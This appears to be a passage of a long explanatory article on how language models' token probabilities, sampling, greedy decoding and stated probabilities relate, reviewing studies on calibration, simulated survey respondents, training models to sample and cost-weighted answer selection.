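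Part of the gap between base and tuned models could come from the prompts, which included three worked examples for the base models and none for the tuned ones. Jang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the same prompt throughout. They took the difference between the tuned and base models' weights and added varying proportions of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The average probability of the most likely answer rose from 59% to 85% and then 95%.

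Extra training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model trained on trillions more tokens of text that doesn't teach instruction-following. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way developers score answers causes the problem. If a reward depends on one answer at a time, a model does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. The evidence is strongest for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, because the study had no matched pairs of larger ones.

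### Survey answers from simulated people

Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question, and repeat this with many descriptions. They assume each answer is a draw from the range of answers such people would give.

Jang and colleagues used 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, each with a five-point answer scale. They had gpt-4o answer as 100 invented people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. Asking for the percentages in a single call, with no invented people, reduced the distance to 0.22.

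In a separate run, the researchers repeated some of the questions 50 times for the same invented person, and in 57% of these sets all 50 answers were the same. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a real person would often repeat an answer too. But the six facts describing each invented person leave out most of what shapes an opinion, and real people who share all six disagree. Using descriptions of the actual respondents to each question did not help, and the distance was 0.48.

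Here the model couldn't copy the percentages from the prompt, so the result is better evidence of knowledge than the result of the 70/30 task. The model's description beat the simulated people by 0.34 to 0.49 even on the 25 questions where the description was worst. But Pew publishes its results, and gpt-4o's training data may have included some of them. If nobody has surveyed a population, an evaluator can't know in advance whether the model's description of it is right.

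Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question from call to call reduced the distance for simulated people from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. An answer that looks fixed under one wording may change under another. The researchers don't know why the order of the options matters so much.

### When the prompt contains the numbers

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) read token probabilities directly in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, so random sampling did not affect their results. They tested four OpenAI models, up to gpt-4o, and eight open models from the Mistral, Yi, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. In one example, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before the colour. Red should have a probability of just over 50%, but gpt-4o gave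 it 99.7%.

All 12 models did worse than a crude rule that gave 70% to the more numerous colour and 30% to the other, whatever the numbers were. On the study's measure of error, the rule scored 0.15 for marbles, the best model scored 0.30, and always naming the more numerous colour scored 0.47. Some of the models' errors had little to do with quantity. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, gpt-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers.

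The open base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours and the rest on other words. Instruction tuning raised the share on the two colours, but it also concentrated the probability too heavily on one of them. On average, the tuned models had about half the entropy, a measure of unpredictability, that the marble counts implied. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' comparison, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

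A model can also favour the wrong outcome altogether. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave ten open models the same facts in two forms: a multiple-choice question about a probability, and a passage that stops just before the outcome. The models, current in late 2025, ranged from 14 to 235 billion parameters. In one case, 18% of hospital healthcare workers are in surgical wards. Burnout affects 8% of them and 16% of the others, while anxiety affects 13% and 10%. For a worker whose ward is unknown, the chances are

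burnout: 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%

anxiety: 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%

When asked for the chance of anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct option a probability of 99.96%. But when the passage ended just before the most likely diagnosis, the model gave "anxiety" 99.08%. The wording called for a single answer, so near-certainty would have been reasonable for burnout, the correct diagnosis. Greedy selection would miss burnout, and sampling would almost always miss it too. In its explanation, the model calculated both percentages correctly but still concluded that anxiety was more common.

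Mondal and colleagues found this pattern in many of their scenarios, though the comparison isn't quite even. The model had to give one percentage for the multiple-choice question, but had to work out and compare three for the passage. The probabilities weren't always bad. Llama 3.3 70B gave the six faces of a fair die nearly equal chances, but its probabilities became badly uneven once the prompt mentioned the result of an earlier, unrelated roll.

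### Do newer models do better?

Jang and colleagues repeated the five tasks on five other model families, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted a distance above 0.20 as a failure. Sampling failed in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, while listing 20 answers in one call succeeded in all 25.

In a larger test, *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, June 2026) gave 20 models 448 problems, such as drawing a number from a named distribution, predicting the output of a program that uses random numbers, or shuffling a list. It compared 100 separate answers per problem, collected at a temperature of 1, with 10,000 true draws. A model failed a problem only if a mismatch as large as its own would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. An ordinary random number generator passed every problem.

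| Model | Average distance on Jang and colleagues' tasks (lower is better) | Share of UnpredictaBench passed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | not tested |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | not tested | 32.6% |

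GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o in the first test and worse in the second. The tasks may explain the difference. Jang and colleagues listed a few options with their proportions, while most UnpredictaBench problems ask for numbers from a mathematical distribution, and some leave the model to work out which one. Larger models did not always do better either. Qwen3.5's 2-billion-parameter version passed 17.7% of the UnpredictaBench problems, and its 397-billion-parameter version passed 3.4%. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026.

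Sampling only a few answers per problem, instead of 100, would have hidden the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of problems with two answers each and 34% with 20.

Abaskohi and colleagues switched reasoning off for their main results. Turning it on for four models raised the pass rate on the text and code problems by between zero and 3.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B's reasoning included a variety of numbers, but its final answer tended to be the same one. Temperature made more difference for the leading model, Nemotron, whose pass rate on these problems rose from about 5% at 0.1 to 40% at 1.2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the token probabilities already had the same faults as the sampled answers.

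The paper reports that instruction tuning slightly raised the pass rates of three small models, which would conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding. But its other figures imply that the rates for two of the three fell, from 11.3% to 2.8% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 16.6% to 13.3% for Qwen3.5 2B. The conflict may just be a sign error.

### Training models to sample

If training can narrow the probabilities, further training might widen them again. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (May 2026) tested two ways to do this on 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Both used prompts that asked for one random number from a named distribution.

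The first method gives the model the right probability for every next token. Suppose the answer should be 12 with probability 20%, 15 with 30% and 27 with 50%, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 or 2 with probability 50% each. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 40%, and 5 with 60%. The second method, which is simpler, draws many numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them as ordinary example answers, so the examples together approximate the right proportions.

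The two methods worked about equally well. The researchers trained on 24 types of distribution and tested on 12 others and on new settings of the original 24. The error typically fell by a factor of two to four.

Some of the gain carried over to requests that mention no distribution, such as naming a random city or animal. With the first method, the share of distinct answers among 100 draws rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3 14B. It rose significantly for eight of the 12 models but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. When the models wrote multiple-choice questions and had to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D, most spread them more evenly than before, but seven produced fewer usable questions under the first method. Both methods also made the models worse at arithmetic, possibly because they were trained to give short answers without working.

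*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, September 2026) used reinforcement learning instead. It started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which gave heads a 67.8% probability when the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time.

Their training method draws a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Giving the whole group a single score for matching the target would teach the model nothing, because no answer would then be above average. The researchers instead score each answer by whether the rest of the group gave it too rarely or too often:

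score = 2 × (target probability of this answer − its share of the other answers)

If the target for "rain" is 30% and only 10% of the other answers are "rain", a "rain" answer scores 2 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.40. A "no rain" answer scores about 2 × (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.40. Training therefore makes "rain" more common until it makes up 30% of answers. The size of the score matters for rare outcomes. When the researchers used only its sign, not its size, the model overproduced or dropped outcomes too rare to appear reliably in a group of 64 answers.

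The table shows results on five types of distribution absent from training. The error is the distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
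| Arabi and colleagues' method | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The method removed 36% of the error on these unfamiliar distributions, compared with 79% on most of those used in training. Results for the biased coin also improved, but its 0.5% chance of heads still came out as 4.1%.

In a second experiment, training the same model on descriptions of urns and on survey results from different countries removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of both kinds. When the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country, training removed 56% to 69% of the error. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

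Both papers measure how well a model follows a requested distribution. They don't test whether the training improves its forecasts, where the right probabilities depend on how often an event really happens. When a prompt already states the probabilities, a random number generator samples from them exactly and uses less compute.

### Bets against a model's own probabilities

Even when a model assigns some probability to a minority outcome, its decisions may not reflect that probability. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's probability both from its token probabilities and from the number it stated. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the market's odds and $100 to bet, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

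The right bet depends on how the model's probability compares with the market's. Suppose the model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 75%. Then $100 on "yes" pays $133 if the event happens, or $80 on average by the model's estimate. The same amount on "no" pays $400 if it doesn't happen, or $160 on average. The model should therefore bet on "no", even though it gives "yes" the higher probability.

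No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not. The models had no trouble with the arithmetic in a practice round about a fair coin, where GPT-4o and both Gemini models made perfect bets. They may have failed later because they bet on whichever outcome seemed likelier and gave too little weight to the price. That would be much like greedy selection, and the practice round couldn't have revealed it because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

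Better calibration didn't reliably bring better bets. Across four versions of the experiment, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, though with only seven models these figures are very uncertain. The models are also fairly old, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a more recent study, Smolin and Wilder found that highly capable models' decisions mostly fit their stated probabilities. Pal and colleagues leave open whether their models act inconsistently or whether the usual ways of reading a model's belief miss whatever guides its actions.

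### Was the outcome hidden or removed?

Suppose three models answer "no rain" greedily on a day when the true chance of rain is 40%:

| Model | Token probability of rain | Stated probability of rain | "Rain" in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by the answer rule | 40% | 40% | About 40 |
| Removed by training | 1 in 2.5 million | 40% | Almost certainly 0 |
| Missing from both | 1 in 2.5 million | 1% | Almost certainly 0 |

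For the first model, an evaluator can recover the 40% by reading the token probabilities or by sampling. For the second, she would need about 7.5 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing "rain" at least once, and sampling would still lead her to estimate the chance of rain at about one in 2.5 million. The 40% appears only in the probability the model states. The model is overconfident in its token probabilities but not in that stated probability.

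The stated number may still be wrong, so she has to test it against what happens, like any other forecast. The small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues tested named most distributions and their settings correctly, but the individual probabilities it wrote out were as wrong as its draws.

A model that gives rain almost no token probability may have lost that outcome during fine-tuning, or it may never have given rain much chance. If the developer has published the base model, the evaluator can ask it the same questions. If the base model gives rain 35% and the tuned model gives it almost nothing, fine-tuning is probably the cause. The evaluator should also try several versions of each question, because Jang and colleagues' survey results show that reordering the options can bring back some of the missing answers.

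Someone who needs random answers from the second model can ask it once for its probabilities and have ordinary software draw from them. When Jang and colleagues did this with gpt-4o, the average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.03.

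## When is a single best answer the right thing to judge?

Most people who ask a model a question want the answer most likely to be right, not a random draw. If a model assigns a 60% probability to one date for a battle and 40% to another, it should answer with the first date every time. An evaluator who wants to know how often users get the right date should judge only that answer.

### When every mistake costs the same

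Suppose exactly one of several possible answers is right, and every wrong answer has the same loss, *c*. If answer *i* is right with probability *pᵢ*, its average loss is *c*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is lowest for the most probable answer.

Choosing at random can't improve on that. If a system gives answer *i* with probability *wᵢ*, its chance of being right is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

The expected accuracy of sampling an answer is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With dry weather at 60%, rain at 35% and snow at 5%, always answering "dry" is right 60% of the time. Sampling from the same probabilities is right 0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05², or 48.5%, of the time.

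The proof uses the true probabilities, but a model can give the best answer as long as it ranks the most likely outcome first. The winter model that swapped the chances of rain and snow still gave the best answer. Accuracy is therefore a fair test of a model's answers, but it tests the underlying probabilities poorly because it can miss errors like this swap.

### Questions about images

In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out when greedy selection is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as sampling, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat wrong. Visual question answering means answering questions about a picture or chart. The answers are usually short, and in one large dataset about 89% are a single token.

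Their first condition compares the model's probability for its top answer with its probability for a sampled one. Greedy selection is at least as accurate if

average (top answer's probability − sampled answer's probability) ≥ calibration error of top answers + calibration error of sampled answers

Suppose a model's average confidence is 80% in its top answers and 65% in its sampled answers, which implies a 15-point lead in accuracy for greedy selection. If the two calibration errors are 5 and 6 points, they can reduce that lead by at most 11 points, so greedy selection must still be more accurate. If the errors add up to 20 points, the condition fails and either method could be more accurate. A second condition covers models whose top answers are confident and fairly well calibrated but whose lower-ranked answers are much worse.

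An evaluator needs questions with known answers to measure these errors, and she could use the same questions to compare the two accuracies directly. So the conditions are more useful for explaining why greedy selection does better than for deciding whether to use it.

Chen and colleagues tested three open models on three benchmarks: MMMU (university-level problems), ChartQA (charts) and BLINK (visual common sense). They compared greedy selection with six sampling methods at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 2. The table gives accuracy for greedy selection, then for the best sampling method at any temperature.

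| Model | MMMU | ChartQA | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 45.4% vs 43.0% | 83.1% vs 81.1% | 35.3% vs 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.6% vs 49.7% | 82.1% vs 80.2% | 41.6% vs 38.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.8% vs 35.7% | 23.5% vs 22.0% | 39.9% vs 39.8% |

Greedy selection beat the best sampling method by more than the standard deviation across repeated runs in 24 of 27 settings, counting each temperature separately. That count makes the evidence look broader than it is, because the greedy score is the same at every temperature and sampling at a temperature of 2 is easy to beat. But the researchers picked the best sampling settings after seeing the results, which favours sampling, so greedy selection's lead of two to three points for the Qwen models is convincing.

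All three exceptions involved LLaVA-1.5. On BLINK, greedy selection's lead over sampling at a temperature of 1 was too small to count. On MMMU, greedy selection tied with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and lost by 0.9 points at 1. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to poor calibration of the model's top answers. This is plausible, but their evidence of poor calibration comes from ChartQA, where greedy selection still won, and results from one weak model aren't enough to establish the link.

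On 177 chart questions that greedy selection got right and sampling got wrong, only 2.5% of the sampled answers were near misses. Many were far off, such as 26000 instead of 2.6. So the minority answers that sampling recovered here were mostly mistakes, although this set excludes any questions that only sampling got right.

Chen and colleagues got the best results from Qwen3-VL-Thinking 4B, a model that reasons before it answers, by sampling its reasoning and then taking the likeliest final answer. This beat sampling both the reasoning and the answer in 17 of 18 comparisons, though often by less than a point. Choosing both greedily did worse than several sampling methods on BLINK.

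Reasoning also changes what the final token probabilities mean. If a model's reasoning ends with "so it will stay dry", the model may then give "no rain" a 99% probability, even if other runs of the reasoning would have ended with rain. To estimate the model's overall chance of rain, an evaluator has to sample the reasoning many times and count how often it concludes rain.

### When one mistake costs more than another

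Equal costs suit a quiz, but not a road crew deciding whether to spread salt. Suppose a model gives ice a 10% chance tonight. Salting a road that stays clear wastes $1,000, and leaving an icy road untreated costs $20,000 in accidents. The costs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Answer | No ice (90%) | Ice (10%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No ice" | 0 | 20 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 |
| "Ice" | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

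The crew should act on "ice", although the other outcome is nine times as likely. With the crew's costs, "ice" is the better answer whenever its probability exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. Weather services set their thresholds in a similar way. Choosing the answer with the lowest average cost is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Greedy selection from a closed list is the special case in which all mistakes are equally bad.

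Unlike greedy selection, this rule gives different answers for a 3% and a 10% estimated chance of ice. An estimate of 3% when the true chance is 10% therefore costs the crew an extra $1,100 a night on average.

With numerical answers, the best choice may be an outcome to which the model assigns a fairly low probability. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to an essay's true rating being 1, 30% to 4 and 30% to 5, and the error is the distance from the true rating. Answering 1 gives an average error of 2.1, while answering 4 gives 1.5.

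For free text, the loss is usually a measure of dissimilarity. According to *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, Kumar and Byrne introduced minimum Bayes risk decoding to machine translation in 2004, and it helped most when several nearly equivalent translations shared the probability. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) describes the method as choosing the text with the highest expected benefit. Eikema and Aziz tested a version that returns the sample most similar to the others.

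A system that compares whole texts can only pick one it has already generated. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by converting the texts into the outcomes they express, such as ratings or sets of answers. The system can then calculate the best outcome, even if none of the texts contained it.

### Correcting the probabilities before choosing

A rule that weighs costs correctly can still choose badly if the probabilities are wrong. Tomov and colleagues therefore add a correction, in three steps:

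1. Estimate the model's probabilities from 20 sampled answers to each question, after converting each answer into an outcome. "Very harmful, so five", for example, becomes a rating of 5.
2. Correct these probabilities with a formula fitted to questions with known answers. The formula takes weighted sums of the logarithms of the probabilities and turns the results back into probabilities with a softmax.
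3. Choose the outcome with the lowest average cost under the corrected probabilities.

With a perfect correction, no other rule that uses only the model's outcome probabilities has a lower average cost. Suppose the model gives the same probabilities on 100 questions. Any such rule has to treat all 100 alike, so the best it can do is choose the answer with the lowest average cost across them. The correction replaces the model's probabilities with how often each outcome occurred on those questions, so the third step picks that answer.

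These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, one of four open models in the study:

| Task | Greedy | Lowest cost, uncorrected | Lowest cost, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating sentence similarity (average error) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.65 |
| MMLU multiple choice (accuracy) | 80.1% | 80.1% | 89.7% |
| Deciding whether to call a tool (accuracy) | 68.6% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| SimpleQA, answer or abstain (score) | −0.16 | −0.19 | 0.00 |

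Weighing how bad each error is without correcting the probabilities gained almost nothing over greedy selection. Nearly all the improvement came from the correction, which had the advantage of using labelled examples. On the two accuracy tasks, all errors are equally bad, so the corrected rule still picks the most likely outcome. It does better because the correction formula can change which outcome ranks first. Fitting a temperature left both accuracies unchanged because it can't change the top-ranked outcome.

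The SimpleQA result is less impressive than it looks. The test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts ⅓ for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering beats abstaining on average when *p* − (1 − *p*)/3 is above zero, or when *p* is above 25%. After the correction, Gemma and two of the other models abstained on every question. Abstaining was the better policy for models that were so often wrong, but their score of zero doesn't measure how well they could tell easy questions from hard ones.

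Even the improved rule can hide an outcome. When a model rated the correctness of other models' responses from 0 to 4, the improved rule never output a 4. Whenever the model gave 4 the highest probability, an answer of 3 had a smaller error on average. Someone who saw only these answers might conclude that the model never considered a response fully correct.

### What task calibration error measures

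Tomov and colleagues define task calibration error as the average extra cost of choosing with the model's own probabilities instead of the corrected ones. The road crew's costs show how it differs from expected calibration error (ECE), which looks at confidence in the likeliest answer, here "no ice":

| Model's probability of ice | How often ice forms | ECE | Task calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
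| 3% | 10% | 0.07 | $1,100 |
| 4% | 6% | 0.02 | $260 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.20 | $0 |

The third model has by far the worst ECE, but its error doesn't change the crew's decision, because salting is the right choice at both 20% and 40%. The second model is off by only two points, but that puts its estimate on the wrong side of the 4.8% threshold. This explains how ECE could be mostly uncorrelated with the gains from correction in Tomov and colleagues' experiments, while task calibration error tracked them closely.

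The measure is hard to estimate. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, one method gave an estimate of 4.0 percentage points and another gave 12.9. The correction raised accuracy by 9.6 points. Since the true value is the most that any correction of these probabilities could gain on average, the 4.0-point estimate was probably too low.

A low task calibration error also doesn't show that a model's probabilities are right, because it excludes any mistake that leaves the choice unchanged, as in the table's last row. A second crew with different costs might lose a lot from the same forecast, so the result applies only to the costs used to calculate it.

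### Three different distributions

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that researchers often compare a model's token probabilities with the wrong target. They distinguish between imitating text, giving the best response and estimating the probability of an event, and show that each calls for different probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and people write about heads more often than it occurs:

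| Task | Ideal output | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text about the coin | "Heads" as often as writers would say it, perhaps 75% | Compare with similar texts |
| Predict the next toss | "Heads" every time | Accuracy, or the cost of mistakes |
| Give the chance of heads | "60%" | Brier score or another proper score |

Text can differ from the world because people don't report everything they see. Wagner and Abend cite a study in which language models leaned towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model that imitates text gives the right probability of an event only if the texts faithfully report what happened.

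Wagner and Abend argue that a model predicting an unseen outcome should put all its probability on the most likely one, since this maximises accuracy. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model's token probability for "heads" should therefore be 100%, even if its estimate of the coin's bias is exactly right. They call it a "category error" to compare that 100% with the 60% of tosses that land heads and conclude that the model is overconfident. They recommend asking the model to state its probabilities instead, because the accurate answer is then 60%.

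They make a related point about opinions. If a model says the Earth is flat in 10% of conversations because 10% of people say so, each user still sees only one view, and some see a false one stated with confidence. If the model instead gives a single answer that describes the disagreement, every user learns about it.

The argument fits Jang and colleagues' suggestion that rewarding one answer at a time removes minority outcomes. But a system that answers greedily doesn't need to remove them to be accurate, because it picks "heads" even if the model keeps its 40% on "tails".

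The ideal token probability also depends on the training data. If developers train a model on predictions written by people who always name the more likely outcome, the ideal probability for that outcome is 100%. If they train it on the recorded results of many tosses, using the logarithmic score, the ideal is 60%, even when the prompt says "predict". Wagner and Abend accept that dedicated training could produce a sound probability estimator, but they object to assuming that an ordinary chat model is one.

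### Do token probabilities behave that way?

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) provides a useful test because its questions have no certain answer. It asked 17 models whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given ten facts about that person from US Census data, such as age and occupation. People with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so a good forecast must often be well short of certain.

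The researchers read the token probabilities of the two answer options and averaged them over both orders of the options. In a separate prompt, they asked for the probability as a number. The table covers four instruction-tuned models. Calibration error here compares the predicted chance of a high income with how often incomes were high. Ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner.

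| Model | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated | Ranking, token | Ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 85% | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 85% | 84% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 86% | 84% |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 86% | 80% |

Stated numbers were better calibrated than token probabilities for eight of the nine tuned models. About 37% of the people had the higher income, so forecasting 37% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.233. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities scored slightly worse, at 0.24, while its stated numbers scored 0.16.

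The tuned models' token probabilities also moved towards 0 and 1, as Wagner and Abend would expect. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points on average before tuning and overconfident by 22 points afterwards, with no change in how well it ranked people. Tuning made token calibration worse in six of the eight model pairs and better in two.

But the token probabilities contained information beyond the preferred answer, and they ranked people slightly better than the stated numbers did. If a model had put all its probability on the mode, a near-certain high earner would have had the same score as a borderline one with the same answer. A correction fitted to known incomes could keep the ranking and repair most of the calibration, much as Tomov and colleagues did with sampled answers. So it may be a mistake to read an uncorrected 95% as a forecast, but the number still contains useful information.

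Token probabilities from base models aren't always reliable either. In this study, they clustered near 50% and understated how informative the ten facts were, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found such models well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately. The two results are compatible if calibration depends on whether the training text contains many faithful answers to similar questions, though neither study tested that directly.

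Some failures don't fit any of the three ideals. In Mondal and colleagues' hospital example, Llama 3.3 70B gave "anxiety" 99%, although burnout was more likely. A model making its best prediction should put nearly all its probability on burnout, and one reporting the chances should give burnout a smaller lead. By Wagner and Abend's argument, a very high probability can be acceptable for the most likely outcome, but not for a less likely one.

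Limited access to token probabilities is also a practical obstacle. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and only along the answer the model gave. If the model wrote "light rain", an evaluator could see the probability that the answer would start with "no", but not the probabilities of the tokens that would have followed.

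### What stated probabilities can get wrong

Greedy selection can preserve information about a minority outcome when the model's answer is a probability. An answer of "0.40" still gives the user the chance of that outcome, which a greedy "no" would leave out. Cruz and colleagues started the model's reply with "0." and took the most likely digit at each of the next two steps. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a study of forecasting, also collects most of its stated forecasts at a temperature of 0.

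Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that listing a probability for every possible story or essay would be impractical. They think better models can overcome these faults, because a model that states probabilities is at least answering the right question. That is a reasonable account of what to train for, but it doesn't make today's numbers accurate. The Yi model in the table did worse on both measures when it stated its probabilities.

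Good calibration overall can also hide errors about particular groups. In Cruz and colleagues' study, the two models with the largest differences gave Black people scores that were on average 17 and 13 points lower than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. A lender who used one cut-off for everybody would turn down more of the Black applicants who could have repaid.

Expressing probabilities in words adds another source of error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 30% chance and its reader takes the word to mean 15%, the reader gives the minority outcome half the probability the model intended. Using a larger model or asking for an explanation didn't reliably fix the problem, and models that gave the same number each time weren't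 necessarily closer to human usage.

A model may also fail to act on the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder used models' decisions to infer the probability at which each model switched from one action to the other, and compared this with the threshold that the prompt implied. These can differ even in capable models whose stated probabilities are informative. A model could therefore put the chance of ice at 10% and still recommend leaving the road unsalted, even when the prompt includes the road crew's costs, which justify salting above 4.8%. The crew can avoid this by asking the model only for the probability and comparing it with the threshold themselves.
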